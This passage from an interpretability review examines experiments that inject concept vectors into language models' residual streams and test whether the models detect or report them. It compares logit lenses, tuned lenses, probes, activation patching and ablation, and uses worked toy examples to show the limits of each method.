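Rubin and colleagues tested directly whether the information survives. They gave a nine-sentence version of the task to OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers, and injected vectors with four times the norm of a typical residual stream vector. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts which sentence was altered from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Random guessing would give 11.1% accuracy.

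With the injection at layer 0, the probe at layer 24 found the right sentence in 99.1% of trials, and the model answered correctly in 89.6%. With the injection at layer 6, the probe was still right in 83.1% of trials, but the model was right in only 37.7%. So in at least 45% of the layer 6 trials, the probe was right but the model gave the wrong number, even though information about the injection had reached the token where the answer forms.

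The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials while the model saw no examples. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. The persistence of a signal is weak evidence for introspection, because a network seems to need little or no training to carry a readable trace. When OLMo's weights were still random, the probe reached 37.2% for injections at layer 0, compared with 11.3% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance.

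In a separate experiment without a question, Rubin and colleagues blocked all attention from later tokens to the injected sentence in every layer after the injection layer. This completely removed the difference at the later tokens. Unlike Hahami and colleagues' tracking, this was an intervention, but the result was predictable because attention is the only way information moves between tokens.

The drop between layers 0 and 6 also counts against the idea that early injections work because they leave more layers to process the signal. An injection at layer 6 of OLMo leaves 57 layers, far more than Llama 3.1 8B has in total, yet accuracy still falls by more than half. The earliest layers may do something specific that the sentence task needs.

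### Models trained to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts. They used 500 training concepts and added each concept's vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. The training data also included clean prompts and random vectors, for which the correct answer was that nothing had been injected.

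In tests on 121 new concepts, Qwen2.5 32B detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts. Gemma 2 9B detected 90.8% and named 78.2%, but Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. None of the models gave false positives in runs without an injection. The models seem to respond to particular directions, since Gemma rejected 94% of random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. When a vector pushed Gemma towards a specific wrong answer to a factual question, the trained model gave that answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% before training.

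To see how the injected vector becomes a report, Fonseca Rivera and Africa followed it through Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. They injected at layer 28 and defined a "detection direction" as the difference between injected and clean runs at the last layer, averaged over the training concepts. For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity between this direction and the difference at each layer rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41, so vectors for very different concepts gradually turned towards the same direction.

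Some of this convergence is unavoidable. At the last layer, the residual stream has to encode the next word, so injected runs that lead to the same words will differ from clean runs in similar ways. For the concept "anger", the transformed vector strongly favours "Yes" (+95.8) over "No" (−155.9), while the original vector hardly affects either. The detection direction at layer 41 may therefore encode little more than the answer. The gradual rise is more informative because it suggests that no single layer performs the conversion.

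Fonseca Rivera and Africa then predicted the final difference Δ from the injected vector with the formula

Δ = Av + b,

where the matrix A can rotate and stretch the vector, and b is a shift shared by all concepts. For new concepts, the prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true difference. Merely rescaling v gave 0.44. When they added the predicted difference directly at layer 41, the probability of detection was 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 for an ordinary injection at layer 28. The original vector gave only 0.326 at layer 41, slightly below the level in clean runs. By the end of the network, the signal that produces the report is clearly not the injected vector in its original form.

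The amount of rotation is less clear. The paper reports a cosine similarity of only 0.31 for a prediction that uses b alone. But the best-fitting b is the average difference over the training concepts, which is also how the paper defines the detection direction, so b should match new concepts about as well as that direction does, at around 0.75. Unless the two analyses used different settings, one of the figures must be wrong. If 0.75 is correct, most of the change is a shift common to all concepts.

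Another test froze attention outputs at their clean-run values. Freezing them in layers 29 and 30 reduced detection for two of three concepts, but only freezing them in every layer from 29 to 41 brought all three close to the clean level. This also suggests that the conversion is spread over many layers.

The original Gemma 2, before fine-tuning, also transforms injected vectors predictably. Its own version of the formula has a cosine similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the trained model. But adding the original model's predicted difference to the trained model doesn't trigger detection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected an existing transformation towards a new target.

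Training seems to have created the link between this direction and the report. However, the 0.79 might only mean that Gemma processes similar concepts in similar ways, which it would do whether or not it could detect anything. The fine-tuning also badly damaged the model, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A model without this training may detect injections in a completely different way.

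Some evidence suggests that injected vectors also change direction in a model without such training. Macar and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B along d, the average difference between the concept vectors it detects and those it misses. Its replies to ordinary prompts became more assertive but expressed no more surprise. They then computed the corresponding difference from the residual stream at layer 45, after injecting the vectors at layer 37. Steering along this later direction also made the replies express much more surprise. So by layer 45 the disturbance had gained something that the original concept vectors lacked. This could be a sign of registration, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it to answer the detection question.

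### Why the best injection layer varies

Studies that try many injection layers find very different optima:

| Model | Task | Best injection layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | choose the altered sentence | 0 to 5 of 32 |
| OLMo 3 32B | choose the altered sentence | 0 of 64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | detect the injection and name the concept | 37 of 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | detect the injection and name the concept | about two thirds of the way through |

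One likely reason is the position of the injected tokens. In the sentence task, the vector is present only at one sentence, so attention heads have to carry information about it to the end of the prompt. They didn't have to do this in Lindsey's experiments, where the injection lasted through the reply, or in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's, where it was at the last token of the prompt. In one of Fonseca Rivera and Africa's tests, Llama 3 8B detected 35% of injections made a quarter of the way through the network and 88% of those made at two thirds. Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model with the same number of layers, shows the opposite pattern. The comparison is loose, though, because Llama 3 8B had special training, and the paper's main result for it at two thirds depth is only 43.3%.

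The best layer for injecting a concept depends on the task, even within a single model. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident, but accepted it as its own if Lindsey had injected the matching concept before the word. In Opus 4.1, injection worked best at an earlier layer for this task than for detecting injected thoughts.

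The best layer for injection also depends on how researchers define success. In Gemma 3 27B, detection peaks when the signal is injected in the middle layers, while forced identification keeps improving towards the late layers. Macar and colleagues chose layer 37 because it gave the highest rate of detection and correct naming together.

Injection strength also complicates the comparison. Hahami and colleagues scale each vector to length 1, so strength 5 always adds a vector of length 5, which disturbs the residual stream less where the stream is longer. Macar and colleagues use unscaled vectors with an average length of 4,664 at layer 37, so strength 4 adds a vector of length about 18,700. We can't interpret either number without knowing the length of the stream. Rubin and colleagues adjusted for this by scaling their vectors to the typical length of the stream at each layer, and layer 0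 was still the best of the five they tried. Differences in relative strength therefore probably don't fully explain why early injections work best in the sentence task.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected over a band of layers, from 26 to 53, in their two 80-layer models rather than looking for a single best layer. The best layer for detection tasks isn't always deep. For Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald's best layer was 30 of 126.

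The layer where injection works best is different from the layer where the model forms its report, because the result also depends on how later layers process the signal. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, the layer 45 MLP contributes most to detection whether the vector is injected at layer 29 or layer 37.

An injection sweep can still narrow the search. If an injection at layer 37 leads to a detection, the layers after 37 must be able to turn the disturbance into a report. A failure to detect an injection at a later layer is harder to interpret. The injection may have come after a component that detection depends on, or the vector at that layer may have been too weak or a poor representation of the concept.

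## At which layer does the answer appear, and how far can the logit lens be trusted?

Varying the injection layer shows where a disturbance can enter the network and still lead to a report. Researchers look for the layer where the report forms by keeping the injection fixed and reading the residual stream at each later layer, usually with the logit lens. This method takes little compute and its curves look clear, so they are easy to over-interpret.

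### Reading the stream before the last layer

In a model with L layers, a token's final residual stream is

r(L) = r(0) + f(1) + f(2) + … + f(L),

where r(0) is the starting vector and f(k) is the output of layer k. The model normalizes this sum, which brings it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the output matrix W_U to get the logits. The logit lens applies the same two operations to the stream after an earlier layer l:

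logits(l) = W_U · Norm(r(l)).

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes applying the logit lens at layer l as setting the outputs of all later layers to zero, which gives the answer the model would produce if those layers added nothing. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 on GPT-2, where the readings moved fairly steadily towards the final answer.

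A toy model has three layers and a stream of three coordinates. In its output matrix, the row for "yes" is (1, 0, 0) and the row for "no" is (0, 1, 0), so neither uses the third coordinate. Norm divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate). Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. After layer 1, the third coordinate is 5 in the injected run and 1 in the clean run. Layer 2 adds 6 to the "yes" coordinate if the third coordinate is high. Layer 3 adds 12 to the "no" coordinate in every run.

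After layer 2, the injected stream is (7, 1, 5). The average of the squares is (49 + 1 + 25) / 3 = 25, so Norm divides by 5 and gives (1.4, 0.2, 1). The yes-no logit difference is 1.2, and if "yes" and "no" are the only options, P(yes) is 77%. The same calculation at every layer gives:

| After layer | Clean stream | Lens P(yes), clean run | Injected stream | Lens P(yes), injected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
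| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 50% | (1, 1, 5) | 50% |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1) | 50% | (7, 1, 5) | 77% |
| 3 | (1, 13, 1) | 17% | (7, 13, 5) | 34% |

After layer 1, the third coordinate already separates the two runs, but the lens reading is the same for both. Between layers 2 and 3, P(yes) in the injected run falls by more than half, although no layer has removed anything from the "yes" coordinate, which is still 7. Layer 3 doesn't respond to the injection, though someone who saw only the last column might conclude that it suppresses the report.

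### The layer curve for detection

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the lens on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with 64 layers. They made concept vectors from pairs of prompts, one asking the model to talk about a concept and the other asking it to talk about anything. The experiment has four steps:

1. The model processes a first user message and a prewritten reply that contains only a pair of braces. Meanwhile, the researchers add the concept vector at layers 21 to 42.
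2. The researchers remove the vector but keep the cached keys and values from this first turn.
3. The model processes a second message, which asks whether it detects an injected thought in its previous message, and the opening of a reply, "The answer is".
4. The researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next word, both at the output and with the lens at earlier layers.

The model writes no text from which it could infer the injection. Across 16 prompts, random vectors of the same length raised P(yes) by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

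Altered keys and values are available from about layer 22, but the logit lens shows no "yes" signal until about layer 48. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add up the probabilities of several spellings of "yes", including the Chinese 是, because the middle layers don't reliably favour the exact output token. The gap between injected and clean runs peaks around layers 58 to 62, then falls sharply in the last two or three layers. At the peak, P(yes) in injected runs approaches 100% under the best prompts.

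How much of the signal remains at the output depends on the prompt. When the prompt includes the document on how a model might access its earlier states, P(yes) ends at 39.9% in injected runs. Without the document, P(yes) is 0.3% in injected runs and 0.2% in clean runs, so someone sampling replies would conclude that the model detects nothing.

The late fall doesn't always prevent a "yes". In an earlier test of the same model, described in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, vgel searched for the injection layers that gave the highest P(yes) for the concept "cat" and chose layers 18 to 33, a near-optimal range. With the explanatory document in the prompt, P(yes) at the output rose from 53% to 89% for "cat" and from 20% to 73% for "bread", which the search hadn't used.

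### The layer curve for identification

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine concepts and a "no injection" option. They repeated each trial with the list in five different orders, to cancel out any preference for a particular position. At each layer, the lens gave the probability of every number, and these probabilities show how strongly each injected concept i goes with each predicted concept j. Mutual information measures how much the prediction reveals about the injected concept:

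MI = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))].

If the prediction is independent of the injected concept, P(i, j) equals P(i) P(j) for every i and j, and the mutual information is 0. The maximum is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, because nine equally likely concepts leave that much uncertainty and a perfect prediction removes all of it. The researchers dropped the "no injection" option before the calculation, so the measure covers only which concept they injected, not whether they injected one.

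Mutual information follows nearly the same course as detection, peaking at layers 61 to 62 and dropping in the last two layers. At layer 62, it was 0.61 bits when the prompt described the injection accurately without further explanation and 1.05 bits with the document. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits.

For comparison, a model that always recognized one of the nine concepts but could not tell the other eight apart would score 0.50 bits. Recognizing two would give 0.99 bits, and three would give 1.45. The actual results were less clear-cut. With the document, the lens assigned "programming" 99.7% when it was the injected concept, but also 43% on average across all nine injected concepts. "Love" received 38.9% when it was injected and 4.8% on average. "Bread" received 0.2% in both cases.

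Steering makes a concept's name more probable, but this can't explain these results, because the answer is a number in a shuffled list and the vector is no longer present. But Lederman and Mahowald argue that an injection's effects may persist without the model recognizing them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. Detection stayed at chance with the prompt that gave the highest mutual information, so the two curves can have the same shape without measuring the same signal.

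### Late falls in other models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also saw the late fall in their two 80-layer models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Mutual information peaked at layer 78 in both, at 0.92 bits in the Llama model and 1.19 bits in the Qwen model. The 64-layer model peaked at layer 62, so in all three models the fall starts about two layers before the end. This position would fit a fall caused by something the last layers do to every answer.

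Lederman and Mahowald found a similar curve in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In runs that ended in a denial, the ratio of P(yes) to P(no) rose and then fell in the late layers. The same happened in Qwen3-235B across all 821 concepts, at selected layers and strengths.

The late fall is less surprising because the selected runs all ended in a denial. The final ratio in such runs is usually low, so a ratio that is high in the middle layers usually has to fall again. The rise is therefore more informative than the fall, especially since Lederman and Mahowald found nothing comparable on factual questions. Including the runs in which the model claimed a detection would give a fairer picture of the last layers.

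Lens accuracy follows a different curve across layers in the sentence task on Llama 3.1 8B. Hahami and colleagues used the five-sentence version, injected at layer 2, and took the sentence number with the highest lens score at each layer as the prediction. The prediction was right in 28% of trials at layer 4 (against 20% by chance), 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, where accuracy levelled off, and they report no drop in the late layers.

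The lack of a fall may be due to the model, the task or the measure. Hahami and colleagues record only which number scores highest. If the last layers halve all the score differences, the probabilities change but the highest-scoring number stays the same. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use the probabilities themselves, so their measure would detect this change.

### What an early reading can miss

The lens shows only what the stream already contains in the form that the output matrix reads, so it can't rule out that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detects the injection before layer 48. Earlier layers may have registered the injection in other directions, like the third coordinate in the toy model, and layer 48 may be where the network starts translating this into a word.

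The lens can also fail for reasons unrelated to introspection. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one GPT-Neo model, it systematically favours certain words until the end of the network. Even where its readings look sensible, the lens may miss a feature at some layers, because it applies the same output matrix at every layer and layers may represent the same feature differently.

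The low accuracy of 28% at layer 4 in Llama 3.1 8B may be an example. Attention shifted towards the injected sentence in layer 3, so the last token was already receiving altered input before the lens could decode it into a sentence number.

A clear logit lens reading also doesn't show that the model uses the signal. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such methods to non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked word at layer 10, and that information a model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word. The "yes" near layer 60 could contribute to the final answer or be a by-product that the last layers don't use.

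### What a probability at layer 60 means

A logit lens reading of 99% at layer 60 doesn't mean that the model is 99% sure at that point. Ordinary training penalizes the model only for bad probabilities at its output, so the readings at earlier layers need not match how often an answer is right.

The clean runs of the same Qwen model show signs of miscalibration. vgel found two separate rises in "yes" with the lens. The first, in layers 46 to 52, appeared only with both a strong injection and the long explanatory prompt. The second, from layer 52 to about layer 60, appeared in every condition, though more weakly in the clean run. vgel suggests that an accurate but insensitive circuit may come first and a more sensitive, less accurate one may follow, but warns that this is only a pattern and that the lens can mislead.

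If clean runs also show some "yes" at layer 60, the last layers may be correcting an error. With the explanatory document, the average probabilities at the output correspond to yes-no differences of −0.41 logits in injected runs and −4.82 in clean ones. Suppose the last few layers lower the difference by 5 logits in every run. Before them, the differences would have been 4.59 and 0.18, and the lens would have shown:

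| | Injected run | Clean run | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last layers | 99% | 54% | 4.4 |
| At the output | 39.9% | 0.8% | 4.4 |

P(yes) in injected runs would collapse just as in the published curve, but the two runs would be as easy to tell apart as before. The last layers would also have corrected a bad error in the clean run. If the clean reading before the fall was 5% instead of 54%, the gap would have shrunk from 7.5 logits to 4.4, and some of the signal would have been lost. The published layer curves make these cases hard to distinguish because they show probabilities, which hardly change near 0% and 100% even when the logits do. Plotting the yes-no logit difference at each layer would help.

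The drop in mutual information could have a similar cause. With two concepts, if the correct one always leads by 4 logits, the mutual information is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. If the last layers halve this lead to 2 logits, the mutual information falls to 0.47 bits, even though the correct concept still has the higher logit every time.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the "no injection" option before the calculation, so a uniform shift towards it can't by itself explain the drop in identification. This drop fits poorly with the idea that the last layers only block reports of an injection. It fits better with some general change in how these layers treat candidate answers, though the drops in identification and in "yes" may have different causes.

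### Late suppression when counting letters

Models show a similar late fall on a task unrelated to self-report. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and looked at the next word. The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did little better than the chance rate of 33%.

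The activations contained much more information about the count than the answers did. A linear probe on the residual stream at the word's last token recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, on words not in its training data. At the end of the prompt, where the answer forms, the probe's accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%.

Datta and colleagues then used the lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention heads in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP accounted for almost all the effect, about 7.5 points. Larger models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and instruction-tuned versions gave similar results.

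Datta and colleagues call the responsible components "negative circuits" that suppress the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, a default toward "1" explains the lens result equally well. This model nearly always answers "1", so the wrong answers in the lens analysis come from words with two or three of the letter. If late layers raise the logit of "1" for every word, the correct answer will fall relative to "1" in exactly these cases. The same effect will favor the correct answer when the correct count is 1, but Datta and colleagues left correct answers out of this analysis.

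They also tested this causally by copying activations from a prompt with one correct count into a prompt with another, which should push the answer towards the first count. For one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, this had the opposite effect, equal to 10 to 15% of the original difference between the prompts. So at least one component seems to push the answer modestly away from the correct count.

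In the counting experiments, the late layers lowered a correct answer in both base and instruction-tuned models, even though nobody had asked the models about themselves. A late fall in the injection experiments is therefore not evidence of a special mechanism for denying internal states. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B may still lower "yes" for a different reason, since the counting models are much smaller and tend strongly to guess.

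### Tuned lenses, probes and layer contributions

A tuned lens tries to correct for the different ways in which layers represent information. It first passes the stream through a translator, which a researcher trains separately for each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the formula as

logits(l) = W_U (A(l) r(l) + b(l)),

where the matrix A(l) rotates and stretches the stream and b(l) shifts it. The researcher chooses A(l) and b(l) so that the resulting probabilities come as close as possible to the model's own final output. In BLOOM, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the ordinary logit lens.

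A tuned lens is risky for studying a late fall because it is trained to predict the model's final answer and can therefore hide earlier steps. The review cites a 2026 finding by Gurnee and colleagues that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. For example, if patterns that look like "yes" at layer 60 usually end in "no", the lens may learn to show "no" at layer 60, which would remove the fall from the plot without any change in the model.

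A tuned lens trained on ordinary text could still be a useful comparison, because it should absorb any shift that the last layers apply to all text. A fall that remains would more likely be specific to questions about injection. If the fall disappears, the result is ambiguous.

Linear probes, like the one Rubin and colleagues trained on OLMo 3 32B, don't depend on the output matrix, so they can use any direction in which injected and clean runs differ. This makes them better than the lens at finding information in early layers. But high probe accuracy at layer 30 would show only that the runs still differ there, not that the model represents the difference as unusual.

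Probes would be most useful in the last few layers. If a probe separated injected and clean runs equally well at layer 60 and at the output, the late layers would have changed the answer without erasing the information. If its accuracy fell along with P(yes), the late layers would have erased some of the information, or at least made it unreadable to a linear probe. With the explanatory document, the output still separates the runs by 4.4 logits, so the late layers erase at most part of the information under that prompt.

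Researchers can also split the lens reading by layer. The final stream is a sum, so each layer adds its own amount to the "yes" and "no" logits, apart from the rescaling in Norm. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this method direct logit attribution. In the toy model, it would show that layer 3 adds 12 to "no" in both runs and nothing to "yes". In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it could show whether the last layers lower "yes" or raise "no", and whether they do so more after an injection. However, it misses any effect that a layer has through another component.

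### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The late fall could come from components that respond to the injection and push against "yes", or from a general recalibration that makes every confident answer less extreme. The last layers could also add a default "no" to this kind of question whether or not there was an injection. All three can produce the same curve, and more than one could occur in the same model.

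Activation patching could help separate them. The researcher would take the last few layers' outputs at the answer position in the clean run and put them into the injected run at the same position. If these layers push equally toward "no" in both runs, the swap should change little. If they push harder against "yes" after an injection, the swap should remove that extra push and make "yes" more likely.

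Recalibration of confident answers would also make "yes" rise in this test, so the researcher would need a second swap on ordinary questions. For example, the outputs from a run with the question "Is the Earth a star?" could replace those from "Is the Earth a planet?" The explanations predict:

| Cause of the late fall | Swap on the injection question | Swap on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression specific to injections | "yes" rises | little change |
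| Recalibration of confident answers | "yes" rises | "yes" rises |
| Default "no" | little change | little change |

Another intervention would test whether the signal near layer 60 affects the answer. The researcher would remove the difference between the injected and clean runs along the yes-no direction at that layer, then let the remaining layers run normally. If P(yes) at the output stayed the same, the lens would have been showing a signal that doesn't affect the answer. If P(yes) fell to the clean run's level, the signal would be a necessary part of the path to the report, though this wouldn't show which earlier components produced it.

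Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they did not identify the circuits behind their curves or intervene on them. Lederman and Mahowald also used the lens only to read the models' activations, as did Hahami and colleagues.

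## How does activation patching show which component causes the report?

Activation patching replaces one part of a model's computation and tests whether the answer changes, whereas the logit lens and probes read activations without changing them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the standard account of the method, mostly compares two similar prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". In an injection experiment, both runs use the same prompt and differ only in the added vector.

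### One swap, step by step

1. Run the model on the prompt without an injection and save its activations.
2. Run it again with the injection and save those too.
3. Choose a component and a token position, for example the output of one MLP at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins.
4. Repeat one of the two runs, but overwrite the chosen activation with its saved value from the other run. All later layers compute as usual from the altered state.
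5. Measure the answer, for example with the yes-no logit difference.
6. Repeat for other components and positions.

The change is easier to compare across components as a share of the total difference between the runs:

effect = (patched − baseline) / (source − baseline).

The baseline is the result of the receiving run before the patch, and the source is the result of the run that supplies the activation. An effect of 0 means the swap didn't change the result, and an effect of 1 means it moved the result all the way from the baseline to the source.

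Suppose the yes-no difference is −5 in the clean run and +1 in the injected run. Putting an MLP's output from the injected run into the clean run raises the difference from −5 to −2, so the effect is (−2 + 5) / (1 + 5) = 0.5. Putting the same MLP's output from the clean run into the injected run lowers the difference from +1 to −0.5, so the effect is (−0.5 − 1) / (−5 − 1) = 0.25. Both swaps use the same component and the same two saved values, but their effects need not match.

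The ratio is unreliable for injections that the model hardly reacts to. If the injected run ends at −4.8 instead of +1, a stray shift of 0.3 logits counts as an effect of 150%. It's safer to give the shift in logits as well.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Putting clean values into an injected run tests necessity. If the "yes" disappears, the model needed the injected value to produce it. Putting injected values into a clean run tests sufficiency, because a "yes" then shows that this one change was enough. Heimersheim and Nanda call these tests noising and denoising. (Their "clean" run is the one that shows the behavior, which here is the injected run.)

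A toy network shows how either test can mislead. Components A and B both output 0 in the clean run and 1 in the injected run. When a later component, C, is active, it adds 6 to a yes-no difference that is otherwise −5. In one version of the network, C is active when at least one of A and B outputs 1, and in the other, only when both do.

| What C needs | Swap | Yes-no difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
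| A or B | clean A into injected run | stays at +1 | 0 |
| A or B | injected A into clean run | −5 to +1 | 1 |
| A and B | clean A into injected run | +1 to −5 | 1 |
| A and B | injected A into clean run | stays at −5 | 0 |

The results for B are the same, so neither component looks necessary when the two are redundant, and neither looks sufficient when the network requires both. Swapping A and B together gives an effect of 1 in every case, but a real model has too many combinations of components to try them all. Zou and colleagues therefore train a selection procedure that picks a whole set of attention heads at once, separately for each direction of the swap. Because this procedure can overfit its training data, they test the chosen heads on new concepts and new candidate tokens.

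Real components usually fall between these extremes. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a patching effect combines a component's own effect with interactions that depend on the state of other components. They prove that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, and that they are negligible where the model is nearly linear between the two. Stronger injections increase this distance, so single-component results are probably less trustworthy at strength 8 than at strength 2.

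Component C passes both tests in both networks only because it comes last, so its injected output already contains whatever A and B computed. A late component can therefore be sufficient for a "yes" even if the network detected the injection much earlier.

Neither test shows that a component is the only one that could produce the report. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point about patching in general in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supports. One of their examples is describing a patching result as "the circuit" for a behavior. They inferred the strength of claims partly from verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely, so the audit measures how claims are worded more than whether they are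 wrong.

### The injected vector travels too

Swapping the whole residual stream at some layer, the most obvious choice, is nearly useless after an injection, because the injected vector is part of the stream and gets carried into the clean run. If the injection is at layer 37 and the researcher swaps the stream at layer 40 at every token position, all later layers receive exactly what they received in the injected run. The effect is 1, as it would be for a swap at layer 50 or 60.

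*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that swapping all the activations at a complete cut always reproduces the full effect. A complete cut is a set of activations through which every difference between the two runs has to pass. Because every complete cut gives the same result, this swap can't show where the report forms.

Swapping the residual stream at the answer position alone can miss information if later layers can still pick up differences from other positions. When researchers inject only at an earlier sentence, this swap can show by which layer enough information has reached the answer position, but not which component brought it there. In Lindsey's experiment, the injection also covers the answer position, so the swap again copies the injected vector.

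Swapping one component's output avoids most of this problem. If patching an MLP's output from the injected run into a clean run makes the model answer "yes", the injected vector can't have raised "yes" directly, because it isn't in the clean run's residual stream. The component could still pass on a copy of the vector, so researchers should check for one. The opposite swap patches a component's clean output into the injected run, so the vector stays in the residual stream while that component behaves as if the vector were absent.

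*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* applies both swaps to Gemma 3 27B, layer by layer, with separate tests for the MLPs and the attention heads. The necessity test replaces a component's output with its average output over clean runs.

### Paths and features

Swapping a component's output affects everything that comes later. Path patching restricts the change to one later component, while all the others still receive the original value. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two arrangements that give the same result in an ordinary swap. An early component might affect the answer only through a later MLP, or it might affect the answer directly while the MLP only strengthens or weakens the signal. This distinction matters for the late fall in "yes" because the last layers might carry the anomaly signal to the output or only turn it down.

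A swap can also be narrower than a component. An MLP's output combines many features, and a transcoder gives an approximate list of them. To change one feature, Macar and colleagues add

Δ = (T − F) × W

to the MLP's output, where F is the feature's current activation, T the target activation and W the direction in which the feature writes, scaled to length 1. If a feature has activation 2 in the injected run and 10 in the clean run, restoring its clean value adds 8W and leaves the rest of the output unchanged.

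Working with transcoder features allows much more specific claims, but those claims depend on the transcoder, a separately trained approximation of the MLP. Zou and colleagues object that its features may not match the model's own computation, so they study attention heads. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching large parts of the network first, then smaller ones, and leaving path patching until last.

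Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, they can test it more strictly by replacing everything outside the circuit with clean values and checking whether the injected run still produces a report. Swapping single components can suggest which ones belong to the circuit, but it can't show that the list is complete.

### Removing a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution without taking a value from a matching run. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to an average. Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer swapping values between runs, which lets a researcher change one property while controlling for others. They consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for the network.

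Suppose a component outputs 10 in the injected run and 6 in the clean run. Restoring the clean value changes the component's output by 4, while zero ablation changes it by 10 because it also removes the 6 that both runs share. That shared part might have nothing to do with injections and might just keep the reply grammatical.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such interventions on a common scale. They work with pairs of true and false statements, but the same scale can describe an injected and a clean run:

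λ = 2(v − m) / (a_injected − a_clean),

where v is the value the researcher inserts and m is the midpoint between the component's two natural values. Here m = 8. Leaving the injected value in place gives λ = 1, and the clean value gives −1. Zero ablation gives −4, far beyond anything that the difference between the runs would produce.

The result of mean ablation depends on which activations are averaged. Replacing a component's output with its average over ordinary text removes its response to the question as well as its response to the injection. Macar and colleagues instead average over clean runs of the same prompt, which comes closer to isolating the injection.

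### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching every component requires a separate run for each one. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that uses the gradient g, the rate at which the yes-no difference changes with a component's activation a:

estimated effect in logits = g × (a_source − a_baseline).

This estimate can be badly wrong where a component switches on. For example, an MLP unit's input might be 1 in the clean run and 5 in the injected run. The unit adds nothing to the yes-no difference when its input is below 3, and adds the excess over 3 when its input is higher. Swapping the injected input into the clean run therefore raises the difference by 2. But a tiny change to the input in the clean run has no effect, so g = 0 and the estimate is 0. In the injected run, g = 1, so the estimated effect of restoring the clean input is −4, while the true effect is −2.

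Integrated gradients average g over the steps between the two values. Here the unit is off for half of the steps and on for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is correct. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a version of this method to find the connections through which steering vectors affect refusals. For anomaly detection, a plain gradient seems a poor choice because, when taken on the clean run, it could easily miss a component that responds only to unusual states. Gradient estimates still need to be checked by direct patching.

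### Is the effect specific to reports?

A swap that turns "no" into "yes" may have transferred a detection or made the model answer "yes" to any question. The simplest control is to repeat the injection and the swap with factual questions whose answer is "no". These questions should start with about the same difference between the "yes" and "no" logits as the detection question, because different starting points made earlier comparisons of logit shifts unreliable.

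An experiment can also avoid "yes" altogether, as the sentence task does. Zou and colleagues ask the model to choose among ten position labels and "none", although a general bias against answering "none" could still look like detection.

Macar and colleagues use forced identification as a control for their ablations. If the model can still name the concept when the reply already claims a detection, the ablation hasn't simply erased the concept or ruined the model's ability to answer. If the model also fails to name the concept, the result is ambiguous, because the component may serve both tasks or the ablation may have damaged the model. Running the same ablation on ordinary text and checking output quality would help distinguish these two explanations.

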